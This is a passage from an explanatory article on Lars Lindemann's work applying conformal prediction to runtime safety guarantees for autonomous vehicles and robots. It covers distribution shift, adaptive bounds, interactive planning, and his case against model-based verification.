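The 92 is not alarming, because a result that low or lower would occur about one time in eight even if the true coverage were exactly 95 percent.

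### An average can hide the hard cases

A 95 percent guarantee is an average over all the situations in which the system operates. If 90 percent of them are easy and the bound holds in 99 percent of those, it could hold in only 59 percent of the hard ones, such as crowded pedestrian crossings, and still reach 95 percent overall.

Statisticians have shown that a guarantee for every individual situation is impossible without further assumptions. As a partial remedy, the survey describes training a second model to estimate how large the error will be, then dividing each error by that estimate before ranking. The bound is then larger where prediction is harder. The formal guarantee still holds only on average, but failures should be less concentrated in the hard cases.

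The calibration data may also be unrepresentative by chance, and the true coverage for that data set is then below 95 percent. More data make this less likely. To guard against it, engineers can raise the level in the ranking formula by √(ln(1/β)/(2K)), where β is the accepted chance of a bad sample. With β = 0.01 and 1,000 trajectories, the level rises from 0.95 to about 0.998, so the bound is nearly the largest error in the calibration data. With 10,000, it rises only to about 0.965. A sharper formula in the survey gives about 0.981 for 1,000 trajectories.

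### When deployment differs from calibration

The ranking argument fails if the new error comes from a different distribution from the old ones. This is a serious problem in robotics, where calibration data often come from a simulator and the weather or traffic may change after deployment. Lindemann and his colleagues have used two main remedies for these shifts.

Robust conformal prediction assumes a known limit on the size of the shift. One common measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is at most ε, the level in the ranking formula rises from 1 − d to about 1 − d + ε. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) applied robust conformal prediction to the direct and indirect methods. It also introduced a version of the indirect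 method that bounds the value of each basic condition instead of the system's state.

In the survey's F-16 example, Lindemann and colleagues lowered the average starting altitude from 1,000 to 998 feet and raised the average speed from 650 to 651 feet per second. They estimated the resulting shift at 0.129. With an allowed failure rate of 20 percent, correcting for this shift raised the level from 0.80 to about 0.93. The ordinary direct method fell short of 80 percent coverage, while the robust version exceeded it. The indirect method met the target even without the correction because it was already conservative enough.

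Even with this small shift, an allowed failure rate of 5 percent would require a level of about 1.08. Levels cannot exceed 1, so the bound would be infinite. Engineers also need a value for the limit ε, which they can estimate if they have data from the new conditions but otherwise have to guess.

Lindemann was a best-paper finalist in 2024 at the International Conference on Cyber-Physical Systems, almost certainly for the robust paper. It appeared at that conference, and the survey's biographies list both Zhao and Lindemann as finalists, Lindemann as an advisor.

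The other remedy, adaptive conformal prediction, makes no assumption about the shift and adjusts the bound during operation. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022), Anushri Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues used it for robots moving among other agents. In the basic version, the controller updates its working failure rate dₜ after each step:

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + γ(d − eₜ),

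where eₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With d = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.019, which widens the next bound. Each success raises it by 0.001, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

Adaptive bounds add little caution while predictions are good, but they react only after a miss. Their guarantee covers only the long-run average, so misses could cluster at a busy crossing. Cleaveland and colleagues judged guarantees of this kind insufficient for safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars. Adaptive bounds are therefore more convincing as a backup than as the main safety argument.

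The survey also covers a weighted version of conformal prediction for situations where the mix of inputs, such as traffic scenes, changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. This version adds no unnecessary caution, but engineers must know how much more or less common each input has become.

### When the robot changes what others do

In the planning paper, Lindemann and colleagues assumed that the robot's route does not affect how the people around it move. Pedestrians do react to cars, but the group argued that the assumption is approximately true when a car drives cautiously enough not to disturb anyone. This is plausible for a car that keeps its distance, but less so for one that has to merge into dense traffic, because it depends on others to make room.

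A small effect weakens the guarantee only slightly. The survey cites a result that lowers the guaranteed probability from 1 − d to 1 − d − d′, where d′ grows with the difference between how people move with and without the robot. Robust bounds can also account for the effect if engineers know its maximum size, and adaptive bounds can adjust as it appears.

The harder problem is that the bounds determine the robot's route, the route changes how people move, and their new behaviour may make the bounds wrong. The survey lists this as an open problem, and later work such as *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses it.

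## ETH Zurich: present group, recent work and stated views on safe AI

Lindemann left USC in 2025 for his current post at ETH Zurich, though the month he started is unconfirmed. An automatically generated ScholarLink profile, *Dr. Lars Lindemann*, lists him as head of the Algorithmic Systems Theory Laboratory in the university's Automatic Control Laboratory. Such profiles are often unreliable, so the group's name is less certain than the appointment.

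Lindemann continued to work on conformal prediction with colleagues at USC through the year of the move. In March 2025, Lindemann and colleagues taught a tutorial based on their survey, with publicly released coding examples, and in August they posted the survey's third version. They want methods that work on complex systems, carry formal guarantees and are simple enough for a novice to extend.

### Why he considers learned systems fragile

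Lindemann has made much the same case for safety research since he was a postdoc. He argues that machine learning has greatly improved autonomous systems but has also created new safety and reliability problems, because complicated algorithms now operate in surroundings their designers do not fully know. He made this argument at Purdue in 2022 and repeated it almost word for word at Oxford, in *Verifiable Learning-Enabled Systems using Conformal Prediction*, and in *Predictive Runtime Verification of Learning-Enabled Systems with Conformal Prediction*.

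One of the tutorial slides puts it more bluntly: "Learning-enabled CPS are fragile", where CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, or machines controlled by software. The slides also show where such machines use trained models. A network may estimate the machine's position from camera images, and the controller that acts on this estimate may also be learned. Errors in the estimate therefore carry over to the controller. If the network places a car 0.3 m to the left of its true position, even a perfect controller will compute its command for that incorrect position.

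### The case against model-based verification

He explained his preferred remedy most directly in a talk for the monthly Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars. Guaranteed safe AI is a research programme to develop AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, meaning stated limits on the risk of failure that rest on more than good test results. One prominent proposal is to write a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how its actions affect them, and then prove that the system meets its safety requirement in that model.

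In *Verifiable AI-Enabled Autonomous Systems with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann recommended conformal prediction for its simplicity, generality and efficiency, contrasting it with "inefficient and conservative model-based verification techniques". These techniques typically use equations for the system to compute every state it could reach from a set of possible starting states. If none of those states violates the requirement, the system is safe in the model.

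Neural networks are the clearest example of why verification has been called inefficient. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, and the network follows a different linear formula for each combination. With 300 units there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification programs can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network. Networks that process camera images are also hard to verify because nobody has an exact description of all the images a street can produce.

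The charge of conservatism concerns the set of reachable states, which computers usually can't calculate exactly. They use a simpler shape that is slightly too large. If each step makes the set 5 percent too wide and nothing offsets the excess, the set is about seven times too wide after 40 steps. It may then include a collision that could never happen, in which case the proof fails even though the system is safe.

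Conformal prediction avoids both difficulties because it uses only recorded inputs and outcomes. The calculation is the same for a network with 300 units as for one with millions, so Lindemann has a strong case on generality.

His claim of efficiency holds for computation but not for data. Limiting the failure rate to one in a million takes at least 999,999 calibration runs, which would mean 19 years of continuous driving if each run were a ten-minute drive. A simulator can produce the runs much faster, but then the guarantee applies only to the simulator unless engineers account for how it differs from real roads. Conformal prediction can also be conservative, as the separate bounds for each time step were in the survey's pedestrian test. Part of its advantage comes from giving a weaker guarantee, since it limits how often failures occur but does not rule them out.

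### What a computed risk means to an operator

In the seminar talk, Lindemann used conformal prediction to warn of failures while a system is operating. He presented two methods from his USC work for computing the probability that a system will violate its requirement, describing the direct method as accurate and the indirect method as interpretable. This probability needs to be interpreted carefully.

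Suppose a network predicts that an aircraft will clear its minimum altitude by 120 m. In two of 99 calibration runs, the network overestimated the clearance by at least that much. One way to estimate the risk that the aircraft won't clear the minimum is to add one to those two for the new run and divide by 100, which gives 3 percent.

If operators rate every flight in this way, on average at most 3 percent of all flights will both receive a rating of 3 percent or less and violate the requirement. If only ten flights in a hundred receive such a low rating, three of those ten could still fail without contradicting the guarantee. A rating of 3 percent therefore doesn't mean that a particular flight has a 97 percent chance of success. The rating is still a sound basis for an alarm, because it limits how many failures the alarm misses across all flights.

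### Data or a world model

A proof based on a world model can cover events that nobody has recorded. If the model of a warehouse includes collapsing shelves, the proof can show that a robot stays safe when a shelf collapses, even if none ever has. Calibration data from that warehouse would contain no collapse, so a conformal bound offers no specific protection against one.

However, the proof applies only when the model's assumptions hold. If the model assumes that pedestrians never move faster than 2 m per second, the proof doesn't cover a running child, and it contains no warning of the omission. Calibration data include running children if engineers recorded any, but a bound that holds on average may still be too small for such rare cases.

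Each approach thus depends on an assumption that its mathematics cannot check, either that the world model is accurate or that future conditions resemble the recorded ones. In the talk, Lindemann addressed the second assumption with robust conformal prediction, though this still requires a limit on how much the conditions differ.

The two approaches can also be combined, and Lindemann's research separates them less sharply than his abstract does. His method for planning around pedestrians already combines a model of the robot with an error bound computed from data. More generally, if a proof holds for prediction errors of up to C, and conformal prediction shows that errors stay below C with at least 95 percent probability, then its conclusion holds with at least that probability. A world model would then need a measured error bound, which is easier to obtain than a perfect description of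 the world.

Both approaches require someone to state precisely what counts as safe. For the systems Lindemann discusses, this is feasible because STL can easily express requirements such as a distance to a pedestrian or a minimum altitude. His seminar abstract covers autonomous driving, intelligent transportation and robotics, and the tutorial slides add warehouses, agriculture, space exploration and disaster recovery. The abstract does not mention language models, AI regulation or catastrophic risk, and his appearance in the series is not evidence of a view on any of them.
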